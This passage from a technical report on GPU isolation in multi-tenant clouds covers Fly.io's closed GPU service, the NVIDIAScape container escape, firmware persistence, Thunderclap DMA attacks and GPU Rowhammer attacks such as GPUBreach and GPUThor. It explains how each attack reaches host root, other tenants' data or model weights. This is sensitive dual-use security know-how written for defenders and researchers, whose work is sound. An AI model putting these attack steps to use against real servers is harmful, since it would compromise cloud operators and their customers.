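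Slicing itself was possible. In July 2025 Amazon Web Services began renting out parts of an NVIDIA L4, according to its *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025). The smallest part is one-eighth of the card, with 3 GB of memory.

Fly.io ended up with whole GPUs largely because the alternatives failed, but that choice also has security advantages. It keeps NVIDIA's large driver out of the host's kernel. Customers also never use the same card at the same time, which rules out timing attacks through the card's caches. MIG is meant to prevent such attacks by giving each instance its own part of the cache, but *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports a side channel that crosses MIG's partitions.

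NVIDIA recommended a simpler design, in which Kubernetes, a system for distributing containers across servers, would run customers' containers on a shared Linux kernel. CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, shows the risk of that design. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* (2025) explains how a malicious container could escape through the toolkit, which connects containers to the host's GPU driver. When a container started, the toolkit ran a helper program as root on the host. The helper accepted environment variables, settings that a program receives at start-up, from the container's image. An attacker could set one of these, `LD_PRELOAD`, to make the helper load a library from the image. The attacker's code then ran as root on the host, where it could steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on that server. The attack took three lines of build instructions. NVIDIA published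 a security bulletin on 15 July 2025, and three days later the public vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), listed no known exploitation. If each customer had a separate virtual machine with its own copy of the toolkit, the same escape would give the attacker control of only their own guest. Reaching another customer would take a second flaw, for example in the hypervisor. Putting several customers' containers in one virtual machine removes that protection, because they again share a kernel.

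### Separate servers and outside assessments

Fly.io put GPU Machines on dedicated servers rather than relying on the virtual machine alone. If someone used a GPU to break into a host or crash it, customers without GPUs would be on other hardware. GPU customers sharing a server would still be exposed to one another.

This separation was expensive because Fly.io could place a customer on a GPU server only if that customer needed a GPU. Suppose a server had 64 processor cores and four of the smaller A100s. Fly.io's standard configuration for that GPU came with eight cores, so renting out all four would leave 32 cores idle. On a mixed server, the company could have sold those cores to customers who didn't need GPUs. Fly.io doesn't publish utilisation figures, but says its GPU servers were "drastically less utilized" than the others and therefore less cost-effective.

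Fly.io also paid two security firms, Atredis and Tetrel, for large assessments of its GPU deployment. The assessments covered both the hardware and the operating-system environment, according to the abstract of *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io*, a talk by the company's security director (Braun, 2025). Assessing the hypervisor alone would have missed much of the risk. The talk also covered the internal design of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs and attacks over PCIe, including the role of the ACS and ATS settings.

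According to a summary of Braun's talk, data-centre technicians had installed NVLink cables without authorisation. NVLink connects NVIDIA GPUs directly and is separate from PCIe. Neither ACS nor the IOMMU checks its traffic, so a server could have correct PCIe settings and still have an unwanted path between two customers' GPUs. An operator who uses outside technicians therefore has to inspect the physical connections too.

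### Why Fly.io closed the service

By early 2025 Fly.io had concluded that most software developers wanted a large language model they could send prompts to, not a GPU. OpenAI and Anthropic already sold that as a service. Fly.io could save a few milliseconds of network time by putting a GPU in the same rack as a customer's application and data, but developers waiting for a model to write its answer didn't care about that.

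Customers with large AI projects, by contrast, wanted clusters of H100s, a faster NVIDIA card, and even a whole A100 was a compromise for them. There was some demand in between. In 2024 Fly.io's most popular GPU was the A10, the least powerful it offered, and the company cut the price of the more powerful L40S to $1.25 an hour to match the A10's. Some customers used the L40S regularly, but too few to make GPUs central to the business.

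In *GPU migration* (2026), a thread on Fly.io's forum, a customer quotes an email announcing that the GPU service would end on 31 July 2026. In another thread, *Looking to purchase GPU* (2026), a staff member explained that the company had very few GPU users and had contacted them directly. Neither thread mentions a breach. The year before, Fly.io had written that it was scaling back its GPU service and had not weakened the isolation of its other products.

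Security did affect the business indirectly. Fly.io estimates that it delayed the service by a couple of months. Keeping fast-starting virtual machines also ruled out cheap GPU slices, which might have attracted small developers. Fly.io doubts that enough of those customers existed and thinks the product would have struggled anyway. Its machines without GPUs remain in service, and in August 2026 its head of engineering wrote in *Will the apps and machine platform start winding down?* that they run a very large share of the AI-agent workloads on its platform.

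### Firmware that survives a change of customer

With whole-GPU passthrough, customers use the same card one after another. The resets in the previous section stop work the last customer left running, but they don't necessarily remove changes to the card's firmware. A GPU stores part of its firmware, including the video BIOS (VBIOS) that helps start the card, in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power.

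Suppose customer A finds a way to put malicious firmware in that chip. When A leaves, the host resets the card, and the card starts again from the altered firmware. The hypervisor then assigns the card to customer B and maps all of B's memory for it. The firmware can now read B's data or change B's model weights, and the IOMMU allows it. Even restarting the server wouldn't help if the card loaded the same firmware again.

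Zhu and colleagues (2017) demonstrated part of such an attack. They wrote malicious microcode, a low-level program, for an auxiliary processor on an NVIDIA GPU. It read and wrote the host's memory while still doing the processor's normal job. The attack needed unrestricted DMA, although the researchers also found ways around an IOMMU. For the microcode to survive until the next customer, an attacker would also have to change what the card loads at start-up.

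NVIDIA has made that difficult. In *GPU Security*, Marczykowski-Górecki (2024) assessed passthrough for Golem, a network through which people rent out their computers. He found that NVIDIA GPUs since the Maxwell generation (2014) reserve their most sensitive registers for trusted firmware. Code in the chip's read-only memory, which a customer can't alter, checks the firmware's cryptographic signature. Introl, a company that installs GPU servers, dates firmware authentication to the later Volta generation in *Multi-tenant GPU security* and adds that Turing and Ampere brought encrypted firmware and revocation.

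Marczykowski-Górecki was still uneasy about relying on these protections. NVIDIA doesn't document the relevant hardware and encrypts the firmware, so he thought nobody could audit them effectively in a reasonable time. Researchers had already broken slightly older versions of the scheme. He thought that if someone broke the current version, the flaw would probably be in the hardware, where NVIDIA couldn't patch it. He warned that malicious firmware could then attack the host or other guests by DMA. A working IOMMU would still confine the card to memory that the host had mapped for it, so the most likely victim is the next customer to use the card.

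The simplest way for an operator to reduce the risk is to use cards that reject unsigned firmware. An attacker might still install an old version with a valid signature and a known flaw, unless the card refuses versions that its maker has revoked. Between customers, the operator can also cut power to the card and compare its firmware with an approved copy. Asking the firmware to report on itself is unreliable because malicious firmware can return the expected answer. A trustworthy check has to start in hardware that the customer can't modify. Device attestation, covered in the section on confidential GPUs, is meant to provide such a check.

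### How Google tested and checks its hardware

Google faced the same uncertainty when it launched GPUs on its cloud in 2017. Hansbrough, a Google engineer, described the problem that February in a post quoted in Firmware Security's *Google on fuzzing PCIe*. The GPUs were connected to Google's servers through various PCIe switches. It was hard to confirm that every setting meant to contain the GPUs was correct, and harder to know whether the settings worked. GPU manufacturers didn't release the code for the cards' main functions, so Google couldn't inspect it.

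Google therefore planned for a compromised card and tried to keep it from endangering the rest of the computer. It tested this by fuzzing, which means feeding a system many random or malformed inputs to find ones it handles badly. On PCIe, those inputs can include requests that a normal driver would never cause a GPU to make. Fuzzing suits this problem because it tests the hardware's actual behavior, which may differ from its documentation. It can't prove that a boundary is sound, because the tester may never try a dangerous input.

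Google now describes a broader set of defences in *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024). All of its firmware includes IOMMU settings that guard against "PCIe screamers", devices built to read and write arbitrary PCIe packets. Google is also adding PCI IDE, which encrypts and authenticates traffic on the link, to protect against hardware inserted between two components.

The document discusses firmware persistence for bare-metal customers, who rent an entire server without Google's hypervisor on it. An attacker could rent such a server, examine every component for a weakness, and leave something behind to attack the next customer. Between customers, Google turns the whole system off and on again and confirms that its firmware measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the code, match the expected values.

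Two kinds of security hardware support these checks. Titan, a separate chip on the server, sits between the flash memory and the main components that boot from it. It rejects unauthorised updates and can revoke old firmware with known flaws. Caliptra, a block of circuitry inside a larger chip such as a CPU or GPU, measures that chip's firmware and signs the result. Because Caliptra is inside the chip, an attacker can't defeat it just by tampering with the wires between the chip and its flash memory. If a server's report doesn't match the approved hardware and software, Google keeps the server out of production.

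These are Google's descriptions of its own design, without test results. The document doesn't list the GPU models that contain Caliptra, or specify whether a GPU goes through the full power cycle when it moves from one virtual machine to another. Still, Google designs its own motherboards and can refuse to start a machine whose firmware has changed, options that Fly.io didn't have with commodity servers.

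### Microsoft's advice to administrators

Microsoft is much more cautious when advising organisations that run their own servers. Its hypervisor, Hyper-V, offers passthrough as Discrete Device Assignment. Microsoft's *Plan for deploying devices by using Discrete Device Assignment* advises administrators to use it only where they trust the virtual machines' tenants, because the guest can reach every capability of the device, including firmware updates, which could make the whole system unstable. Microsoft gives this warning even though it requires hardware with ACS.

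For an untrusted tenant, the administrator should ask the device's manufacturer for a "mitigation driver" to install on the host. Without this driver, Windows blocks the assignment unless the administrator adds the `-Force` option, which Microsoft recommends only for prototypes and trusted environments. Some devices are unsuitable even with a trusted guest. Microsoft's example is a network card that regularly writes a health report into memory that the server's firmware has reserved for it. Assigning such a card would be a considerable security risk because a guest has a different view of memory.

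Microsoft has been cautious about this feature from the start. Its paper *Discrete Device Assignment* (2015) says that the company's engineers had full passthrough working by 2010, as a way to test Hyper-V, but kept it out of their products because they found it hard to prove that a system would stay secure and stable once a guest controlled a device. Their main worry was denial of service, because on most machines a PCIe bus error would cause a crash or a hard reset. They changed their minds partly because more virtual machines were running firewalls, storage and other services for the host's own administrators, who had little reason to attack the host.

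Nine years later, Marczykowski-Górecki showed that a guest could still do this kind of damage. He tested NVIDIA GPUs from four generations, and on every one a guest could write to the card's control registers and make it stop answering PCIe requests until someone reset the machine. One host's kernel locked up, and another host froze immediately. The attack worked despite signed firmware and didn't require access to the host's memory.

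Marczykowski-Górecki recommends a design that keeps the customer away from those registers. The operator assigns the GPU to a virtual machine but supplies that machine's kernel and driver, keeps both up to date, and runs the customer's program inside a restricted container. To control the card directly, the customer must first break out of the container or find a bug in the driver. Customers can't choose their own kernel under this design, and he still advises operators to limit access, where possible, to people they trust.

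## Thunderclap: a malicious device behind a working IOMMU

An attacker who controls a card's firmware can keep the card working normally while it reads and changes the memory that the driver shares with it. For years, researchers who built malicious devices didn't test this. Their devices requested addresses all over memory, and the researchers reported that an IOMMU stopped them. In *Thunderclap*, Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues (2019) tested what a device could do if it first behaved like a real one.

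### A network card made of software

The researchers used an FPGA board with an Arm processor that ran Linux and QEMU's software model of an Intel 82574L network card. When the model performed simulated DMA, the FPGA sent real PCIe requests to the computer under attack. That computer loaded its usual Intel driver and exchanged network packets with the card. Because the card was software, the researchers could easily add hostile behaviour. An attacker with such a device can also pick the weakest driver on the system, because the operating system loads whichever driver matches the make and model the device reports.

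The board fitted into an ordinary PCIe slot. It could also connect through Thunderbolt, which carries PCIe over an external cable, so an attacker could hide such a board in a laptop charger or a projector. In a data centre, an attacker is more likely to alter the firmware on an existing card, an attack that the study's threat model includes.

The researchers used nine machines. Only macOS turned the IOMMU on by default, so they enabled it on the other systems that supported it. Windows 7, Windows 8.1 and the Home and Pro editions of Windows 10 didn't use it at all.

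| System | How it mapped memory for devices | What the card could reach with the IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 10 Enterprise | One map for all devices, covering most of memory | Almost all physical memory |
| macOS | One map for all devices | Other devices' data, including network traffic; control of the kernel |
| FreeBSD | One map per device | Other data on shared pages; control of the kernel |
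| Linux | One map per device | Other data on shared pages; all physical memory through ATS |

On macOS, the card could read the screen and keystrokes from a USB keyboard, according to the researchers' summary, *Struck by a Thunderbolt* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2019). It could also read virtual private network (VPN) traffic after the computer had decrypted it.

Markettos and colleagues compare the memory that a driver shares with its device to the system calls that programs use to make requests of the kernel. Attackers have probed system calls for decades, and developers have hardened them in response. Device drivers have received much less scrutiny, and most driver developers assumed that the hardware would not be malicious.

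### A page holds more than the buffer

An IOMMU grants access by the page, and a page is usually larger than the buffer the driver wants to share. An Ethernet packet, for example, normally carries up to 1,500 bytes, while a page has 4,096. Suppose a driver puts a 1,500-byte buffer at the start of a page and maps the page so that the network card can write a packet there. The kernel allocates memory in fixed sizes, so it reserves 2,048 bytes for the buffer and gives the rest to another part of the kernel.

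| Bytes in the page | Contents | Does the card need access? | Does the IOMMU allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,499 | The packet | Yes | Yes |
| 1,500–2,047 | Unused space, perhaps with old data | No | Yes |
| 2,048–4,095 | Other kernel data | No | Yes |

The card can reach 4,096 − 1,500 = 2,596 bytes that it doesn't need, or 63% of the page. If the buffer starts at device address 0x40000000, a write to 0x40000900 goes 2,304 bytes into the page, among the other kernel data. The IOMMU ignores the last 12 bits of the address when it looks up the page-table entry, so it uses the same entry for both addresses and allows the write.

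On Fedora Linux, the researchers examined the pages that the kernel shared with a genuine Intel card. Some of these pages contained a table of functions that the kernel calls to rewrite network addresses. A hostile card could change that table and redirect the computer's traffic to an attacker's server.

macOS and FreeBSD were easier to take over because they kept network data in 256-byte blocks that also held bookkeeping information. This could include the address of a function for the kernel to call when it freed the block. The attack had three steps.

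1. The card finds a block and changes its flags, so that the kernel will use the special function to free it.
2. The card replaces the function's address with that of another function in the kernel.
3. The card reports that it has sent the packet. The kernel frees the block and calls the function that the attacker chose.

macOS loads its kernel at a random offset to make such addresses hard to guess. But the offset was always a multiple of 2 MB, which left the lowest 21 bits of every address unchanged. Two drivers had also left a kernel address in memory that every device could read. The card recognised this address by its last 21 bits and worked out the offset from the rest. The researchers then made the kernel open a terminal with root privileges. Linux keeps these function addresses on a separate page, which prevents the attack, although the researchers couldn't tell whether its developers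 had planned it that way.

A card can also keep a page open longer than the driver intended. Linux removes a buffer's mapping only after the card reports that it has finished with the buffer. When the researchers' card stopped sending those reports, the kernel left the pages mapped and reused the space around the buffers. The card then read decrypted VPN traffic and messages between programs on the same computer, sent over a kind of channel that some programs use for login keys.

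Linux developers responded to Thunderclap by adding bounce buffers for untrusted devices. The device gets a separate area of memory, and the kernel copies data in and out. Copying takes time, as does any scheme that needs more mappings, and this is a particular difficulty for GPUs. Markettos and colleagues recorded the DMA of an AMD graphics card running a game and a benchmark, and found that the card accessed small blocks scattered over far more memory than a network card used. An IOMMU cache with 64 entries covers only 256 KB with 4 KB pages. With 2 MB pages it covers 128 MB, but then even the smallest buffer exposes 2 MB.

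### A mapping can outlive its use

When a transfer ends, the driver removes the mapping, and the kernel must also send the IOMMU a request to clear its cached copy. In *IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability*, Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani and colleagues (2024) found that processing one such request took an average of 2,548 clock cycles (about 1 microsecond) on an Intel Xeon server and 6,968 (about 2.5 microseconds) on an AMD EPYC server. A fast network card may create and remove millions of mappings per second, so these delays add up.

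By default, Linux therefore saves up the requests and clears the cache after 256 of them or after 10 milliseconds, whichever comes first. In this deferred mode, a 200 Gbit/s network link carried 197.7 Gbit/s, compared with 140.4 Gbit/s in strict mode, which clears each entry immediately.

The kernel may reuse a page before the IOMMU has discarded the old translation, which exposes the new data to the device. The researchers demonstrated this on a computer emulated by QEMU, with a malicious network card and an ordinary disk. They filled the disk with the value 0xc0fecafe to make its data recognisable. In one case, the card read a buffer at device address 0xff528000, which the IOMMU translated to physical address 0xe670000. The driver removed the mapping, and the kernel reused the page for data arriving from the disk. When the card read 0xff528000 again, the IOMMU still had the old translation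 cached, so the card received the disk's data.

The researchers propose adding one bit to each cache entry. When the kernel removes a mapping, it writes the address and the device's requester ID to a new register, and the IOMMU marks the matching entry unusable. The kernel can still clear the cache in batches. On the emulated computer, this stopped the leaks caused by old translations, and adding bounce buffers stopped the remaining leaks from shared pages.

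| Mode on the emulated computer | Network speed (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|
| Deferred | 4.73 |
| Strict | 3.51 |
| Proposed hardware | 3.95 |
| Strict with bounce buffers | 3.47 |
| Proposed hardware with bounce buffers | 3.82 |

The proposed hardware is 12.7% faster than strict mode but 16% slower than deferred mode. It exists only in emulation, because the researchers had no open-source IOMMU design to modify. The attack also needs testing on real hardware, where the cache may have as few as 32 entries, compared with 1,024 in QEMU. With so few entries, other traffic could push the old translation out before the card used it. A hostile card could try to prevent that by using the translation regularly.

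*Fast & Safe IO Memory Protection* (Rubin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) presents changes to Linux that aim to reduce the slowdown from strict protection without new hardware. The IOMMU still often has to look up a translation again, but each lookup takes less time because the changes make better use of its other caches, which hold parts of the page tables. The paper reports almost no loss of speed.

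### A device can claim that its addresses are already translated

ATS was the most serious gap that Thunderclap found in Linux. It improves speed by letting a device cache translations from the IOMMU and later send requests that already contain the physical address. A field in the request's header marks the address as translated, and the IOMMU lets the request through without checking the page tables. This works if the device uses only translations it received from the IOMMU.

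The researchers changed their card's configuration space to advertise ATS, and Linux responded by enabling ATS in the PCIe switches. Before this change, the card couldn't access any memory. Afterward, it could put any physical address in a request, mark the address as translated, and read or write all of the computer's memory. *Exploitation from malicious PCI Express peripherals* (Rothwell, 2019) describes carrying out the attack with the simplest network card model that Linux would accept as working.

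ACS can block requests marked as translated, but Linux didn't enable that protection by default. Only two of the test machines, a server and a Dell laptop, supported ATS. macOS and FreeBSD didn't support ATS, so they weren't vulnerable to this attack.

### What the vendors changed

The researchers began reporting their findings to vendors in 2016. Apple changed macOS 10.12.4 to disguise the function addresses and moved the flags the attack needed out of the card's reach, but a malicious card could still crash the kernel. Microsoft added Kernel DMA Protection to Windows 10 version 1803, but only for Thunderbolt devices on computers whose firmware supported it. Microsoft agreed that shared pages remained a concern. Intel's patches for Linux 5.0 enabled the IOMMU and disabled ATS for Thunderbolt devices. The FreeBSD project replied that malicious devices were outside its threat model.

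The work also led to changes in the USB 4 specification, according to a lecture also called *Thunderclap* (Watson, 2025). Intel's *More Information on Thunderclap* considers the problem mitigated on most up-to-date systems that have kernel DMA protection, and points out that the researchers didn't demonstrate an attack with the new protections on. It also assumes that people use only trusted devices and keep strangers away from the computer.

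These changes help laptop users more than server operators. Windows and Linux now treat devices on external Thunderbolt ports as less trusted than cards inside the case. A data-centre GPU is inside the case, so the protections for external ports don't cover it, and its operator has to check the ATS, ACS and IOMMU settings.

### A GPU attack that worked better in strict mode

Two years before Thunderclap, Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs*, found a case in which strict mode was the less secure choice. Their attacker can briefly load code into the host's kernel and wants to leave something behind that security software won't notice. The researchers did this with the malicious microcode for an NVIDIA GPU's auxiliary processor and, separately, with a patch to NVIDIA's driver in memory that later let an ordinary GPU program map any page of the host's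 memory.

Both attacks worked if the IOMMU was off or in passthrough mode. At the time, several major Linux distributions left it off, and NVIDIA required operators to turn it off if they wanted GPUs to exchange data directly with one another.

With translation on, the attacker had to exploit the IOMMU's translation cache. The attacker's kernel code added a false entry to the IOMMU's page tables, and a GPU program used the address it mapped once, so that the IOMMU cached the translation. The kernel code then erased the entry without clearing the cache. The GPU could still use the cached translation, and software that inspected the tables would find nothing wrong.

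In deferred mode this trick fails within milliseconds, because Linux regularly clears the whole cache. Strict mode clears an entry only when a driver requests it, and no driver has a record of the false entry. The researchers could switch Linux from deferred to strict mode by changing a single kernel variable. How long the false entry then lasted depended on how much network traffic was competing for space in the cache.

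| Network activity | How long the false translation lasted | With regular use by a GPU program |
|---|---|---|
| Idle remote login | At least 1 day | Not needed |
| Web radio | 1 hour | At least 10 hours |
| Web video at 480p | 1 minute | At least 1 hour |

Video at 720p made the attack fail even when the GPU program used the translation every minute. A busy AI server would probably push the translation out of the cache quickly too.

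NVIDIA's newer cards require signed microcode, which blocks most of the first attack. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that all major vendors, including NVIDIA and AMD, now recommend turning the IOMMU on. For its Instinct accelerators, however, AMD recommends passthrough mode, which leaves translation off and wouldn't stop a patched driver from giving a GPU program the host's memory. That attack first requires control of the host's kernel, which a customer confined to a virtual machine doesn't have.

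### Timing the shared cache

In IOTLB-SC, Tiemann and colleagues used an FPGA to trace a GPU database's activity through the IOMMU's shared cache, but they couldn't read the data itself. An FPGA is unusual equipment for a cloud customer. DevIOus, by Kim, Park and colleagues, attacks the same cache using ordinary GPUs and network cards with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one computer access another's memory over a network. A customer who rents a GPU already has such a device. Bounce buffers and strict mode don't prevent these attacks, because every access is legitimate. If a server has several IOMMUs, its operator can instead place different customers' cards behind different ones.

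### When the driver runs in a guest

Markettos and colleagues studied how an operating system protects itself from its own devices. They call device passthrough, the job IOMMUs were built for, a "related but distinct problem". Rothwell concluded that IOMMU designers wanted to give virtual machines direct access to hardware and weren't trying to defend against malicious devices.

With passthrough, the GPU's driver takes its buffers from the guest's memory, so any other data in a page it shares with the GPU also belongs to the guest. The hypervisor usually maps all of the guest's memory for the GPU anyway, so a compromised GPU can reach every page there without exploiting shared pages or old translations. It could take over the guest's kernel, much as Thunderclap took over macOS, but it would still be confined to that guest.

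The host must still clear old translations when it takes memory away from a guest. If it gives a page to another customer even a few milliseconds before clearing them, the first customer's GPU could read the second customer's data.

ATS is a bigger threat, because a card that falsely marks its addresses as translated bypasses the guest's mappings and can reach the host and every other guest. The operator should turn ATS off, or use ACS to block translated requests, for any card whose firmware an attacker could change.

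If the driver runs on the host, as it does with containers, vGPU and MIG, the exposed pages can contain the host kernel's data. A compromised GPU may also be able to exploit flaws in that driver through memory the GPU and driver are supposed to share, as *GPUBreach* does. Even on a server that assigns every GPU to a guest, the host usually runs the driver for its own network card, and altered firmware on that card could attack the host in the ways Thunderclap demonstrated.

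## GPUBreach and GPUThor: from flipped bits in GPU memory to control of the host

The Thunderclap attack needed a card that the researchers had built. Since 2025, several teams have got similar results on unmodified NVIDIA cards by running an ordinary GPU program without administrator rights. The program uses Rowhammer, a way of flipping bits in memory that researchers have known for more than a decade to work on ordinary main memory. By August 2026, such a program could give an attacker control of the host even with the IOMMU and the GPU's error correction both turned on.

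### Flipping bits in someone else's row

A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. To read any part of a row, the chip activates the whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. Charge also leaks away by itself, so the chip has to refresh every row regularly. GDDR6, the graphics memory on many workstation GPUs, does this every 32 milliseconds. If a program activates one row many thousands of times between refreshes, some cells in the neighbouring rows lose enough charge to change their value. The program needs access only to the row it activates, so it can change bits in a neighbouring row even if that row belongs to another user or holds data that only the driver should be able to change.

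Memory makers responded with target row refresh, in which the chip samples the rows in use and gives an extra refresh to the neighbours of any that appear to be activated often. The chip can track only a few rows at once, so attackers activate many decoy rows to keep it from tracking the row used in the attack.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first bit flips in a GPU's own memory, using an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6. They hammered four banks, which are blocks of rows that each hold 128 MB on this card, and found eight flips. On a GPU that two users shared by taking turns, one flip in a weight of the victim's image-recognition model cut its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

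GPUHammer found so few flips because it activated rows barely often enough to cause them. The memory controller sends a refresh command at least every 1.9 microseconds, and GPUHammer activated its target's neighbour once between commands. That gives about 16,800 activations (32 ms / 1.9 µs) before the target's next refresh. The weakest cell that researchers later measured on an A6000 needed about 12,300, so only cells nearly as weak as that one could flip.

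In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) raised the figure to about 110,000. Earlier attacks had activated the decoys about as often as the row that did the damage. Repeating the accesses to that row didn't help, because the GPU merged many of them into a single activation. The researchers worked out when the GPU merges requests and how to avoid it. They also found that target row refresh acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, which leaves long gaps for hammering.

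GPUThor reports up to 23,500 times more flips than GPUHammer, but that figure compares GPUThor's result on an RTX A5000 with GPUHammer's on an A6000. The paper also includes a fairer comparison, in which both attacks ran on the same cards for the same time. On the A6000, GPUHammer's method found 22 flips in four banks and GPUThor found 57,247, about 2,600 times as many. On the A5000, GPUThor found 143 times as many, a smaller gain because that card was already much easier to attack.

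### Five attacks in about a year

Three more attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, came between these two, all in spring 2026. GDDRHammer hammered the target from both sides and was tested on 25 GDDR6 cards. GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*.

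| Attack | Cards | Flips per GB | GPU error correction | IOMMU | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 | Off | Not involved | Damage to another user's model |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | 758 | Off | Off | All of the host's memory |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX A6000 | 18 | Off | Off | All of the host's memory |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 | Off | On | Root on the host |
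| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,768 to 377,552 | Off | On | All of the GPU's memory, in about a minute |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A6000 | See below | On | On | Root on the host |

Without an IOMMU, an attacker who uses GDDRHammer or GeForge to take control of the GPU's page tables can make the GPU read and write any part of the host's memory by DMA. The GDDRHammer and GeForge teams' *GPU Memory Exploits* includes a demonstration in which GeForge opens a root shell this way. GeForge reaches the host only when the IOMMU is off, so Tom's Hardware had the condition backwards when it wrote that GeForge works "even when IOMMU is disabled". Many machines run with the IOMMU off, and Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that this is the default in BIOS settings.

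### From one flipped bit to all of the GPU's memory

Flipping a random bit usually only corrupts data. To gain control, GPUBreach and the other 2026 attacks target the GPU's page tables, which the driver stores in the card's memory. A program can't write to these tables directly, but it can try to flip bits in them by repeatedly accessing neighboring memory rows.

Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table points to the page at 0x40000000 in the GPU's memory. One of the flips that *GPUBreach* used changes bit 20 of an entry. The page number starts at bit 8 and pages hold 4 KB, so this flip moves the address by 2¹² pages, or 16 MB, to 0x41000000. If another of the attacker's page tables is at that address, the attacker's program can read and edit it like ordinary data. The program can then write any page number into that table and so reach every other program's memory on the card.

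Most of the work is getting a page table into each of the two places. The driver normally stores page tables well away from programs' data, but it starts to mix the two once the page-table area fills up. The researchers found ways to fill that area and to detect from timing when the driver created a new one. They found 34 bit flips in six memory banks, nine of them in useful positions. Each useful flip took about three hours to find, and the attack then took 17 seconds on average.

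For an AI company, losing control of the GPU's memory may be as bad as losing control of the host. The researchers copied a language model of about 16 GB from a running server in roughly a minute and a half and identified its model family from the weights. In another test, they changed a single instruction in the copy of NVIDIA's mathematics library in GPU memory, which cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models to about 0.1% with little change in speed. Checking the models' weights would not have revealed the tampering. They also recovered a secret key in 44 of 1,000 cryptographic key exchanges on the same card.

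The IOMMU has no part in any of this because the data never leave the card.

### How the host fell with the IOMMU working

An entry in the GPU's page tables can also point to host memory. But if the IOMMU is on, a compromised GPU can reach only the host memory that the driver has mapped for it.

The driver has to map some memory for the GPU so that the two can communicate. NVIDIA's driver shares several buffers with the card, including a queue of messages from the GPU's management processor and a list of memory faults. Normally only trusted parts of the GPU write to these buffers, and the driver uses many of the values without checking them. *GPUBreach* found dozens of places where it does so. In some of them, a check exists but runs only in debugging versions of the driver.

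The main example is a message that occupies several entries in the queue. The message includes its own length, and the driver copies that many entries into a buffer with room for 16. A compromised GPU can raise the length above 16, which makes the driver copy past the end of the buffer and overwrite pointers that it will soon use to write data. The attacker can then write four bytes to a kernel address of their choice, which is enough to give an ordinary process root privileges.

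| Access | Which component makes it | Which check applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading another program's data on the card | GPU | The GPU's page tables, which the attacker has changed | Allowed |
| Writing directly to the host kernel's private memory | GPU | IOMMU | Blocked |
| Changing a message in a shared buffer | GPU | IOMMU | Allowed, because the driver mapped the buffer for writing |
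| Overwriting pointers beside the driver's copy | CPU, running the driver | The CPU's page tables | Allowed, because the driver runs in the kernel |

The IOMMU correctly handled every request it received and kept the GPU out of the kernel's private memory. The attack succeeded only because the driver then corrupted that memory itself, through CPU writes that the IOMMU doesn't check. Bounce buffers, which Linux developers added after Thunderclap, wouldn't help either. GPUBreach changes data that the driver shares deliberately, so the kernel would copy the false length along with the rest of the message.

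The demonstration assumes that the attacker already knows where the kernel's data are in memory, which the researchers say other leaks can reveal. They carried out the whole attack on one A6000. They also tested the route through the driver on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4, a small data-centre card, but had to simulate the flips because Rowhammer produced none on those cards. The driver's flaws don't depend on the GPU model, though, and were present in every driver version tested, from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. Anyone who found another way to control a GPU's page tables could presumably exploit these flaws too.

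### What gets past error correction

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised turning on ECC, which stores extra bits that reveal errors. ECC stopped all the attacks before GPUThor. Lin and colleagues deduced from their tests that the A6000 stores one byte of check data for every 16 bytes. If one bit in such a block flips, the check data identify it and the hardware flips it back. If two flip, the hardware detects an error but can't repair it. Three flips can produce the same check result as a single flip of a different bit. The hardware then flips that fourth bit, records a successful repair and passes on the wrong data.

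How often two flips land in one block depends steeply on how many flips there are. If they fall at random, *n* flips among *N* blocks should produce about

n(n − 1) / 2N

pairs. A 128 MB bank has 8,388,608 blocks of 16 bytes. With GPUHammer's two flips per bank, the chance of a pair is about one in eight million. GPUThor averaged 14,311 flips per bank on the A6000, for which the formula gives about 12 pairs. With ECC off, the researchers found 53 in four banks, an average of 13. ECC had therefore seemed reliable largely because the attacks were weak. Across all four card models, GPUThor produced 387 double flips and two triple flips, most of them on the A5000.

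The researchers then turned ECC on, but only on the A6000, which they owned. The other three cards were in the cloud, and the provider didn't offer the setting. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported the first results in August, when a day of hammering one bank had caused 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. The version of the paper for a November conference covers four banks and reports 94 uncorrectable errors, about one an hour, and still only one silent corruption.

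Each uncorrectable error stops every user's programs on the GPU, which stays unusable until an administrator resets it or restarts the server. Restoring a GPU server in the cloud takes about 0.3 hours on average, according to a study that Lin and colleagues cite. An attacker who caused an error after every 1.02 hours of hammering would keep the server out of service for 0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) = 22.7% of the time, or about five and a half hours a day. Other users would also lose any unsaved work.

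The attack can do lasting damage to the GPU. After each uncorrectable error, the GPU permanently replaces the affected row with a spare, and each bank has only eight spares. After the ninth error in a bank, the card reports that it is defective and eligible for return to NVIDIA. The researchers' A6000 reached this point within 18 hours. They point out that a dishonest owner could use the attack to get a free replacement.

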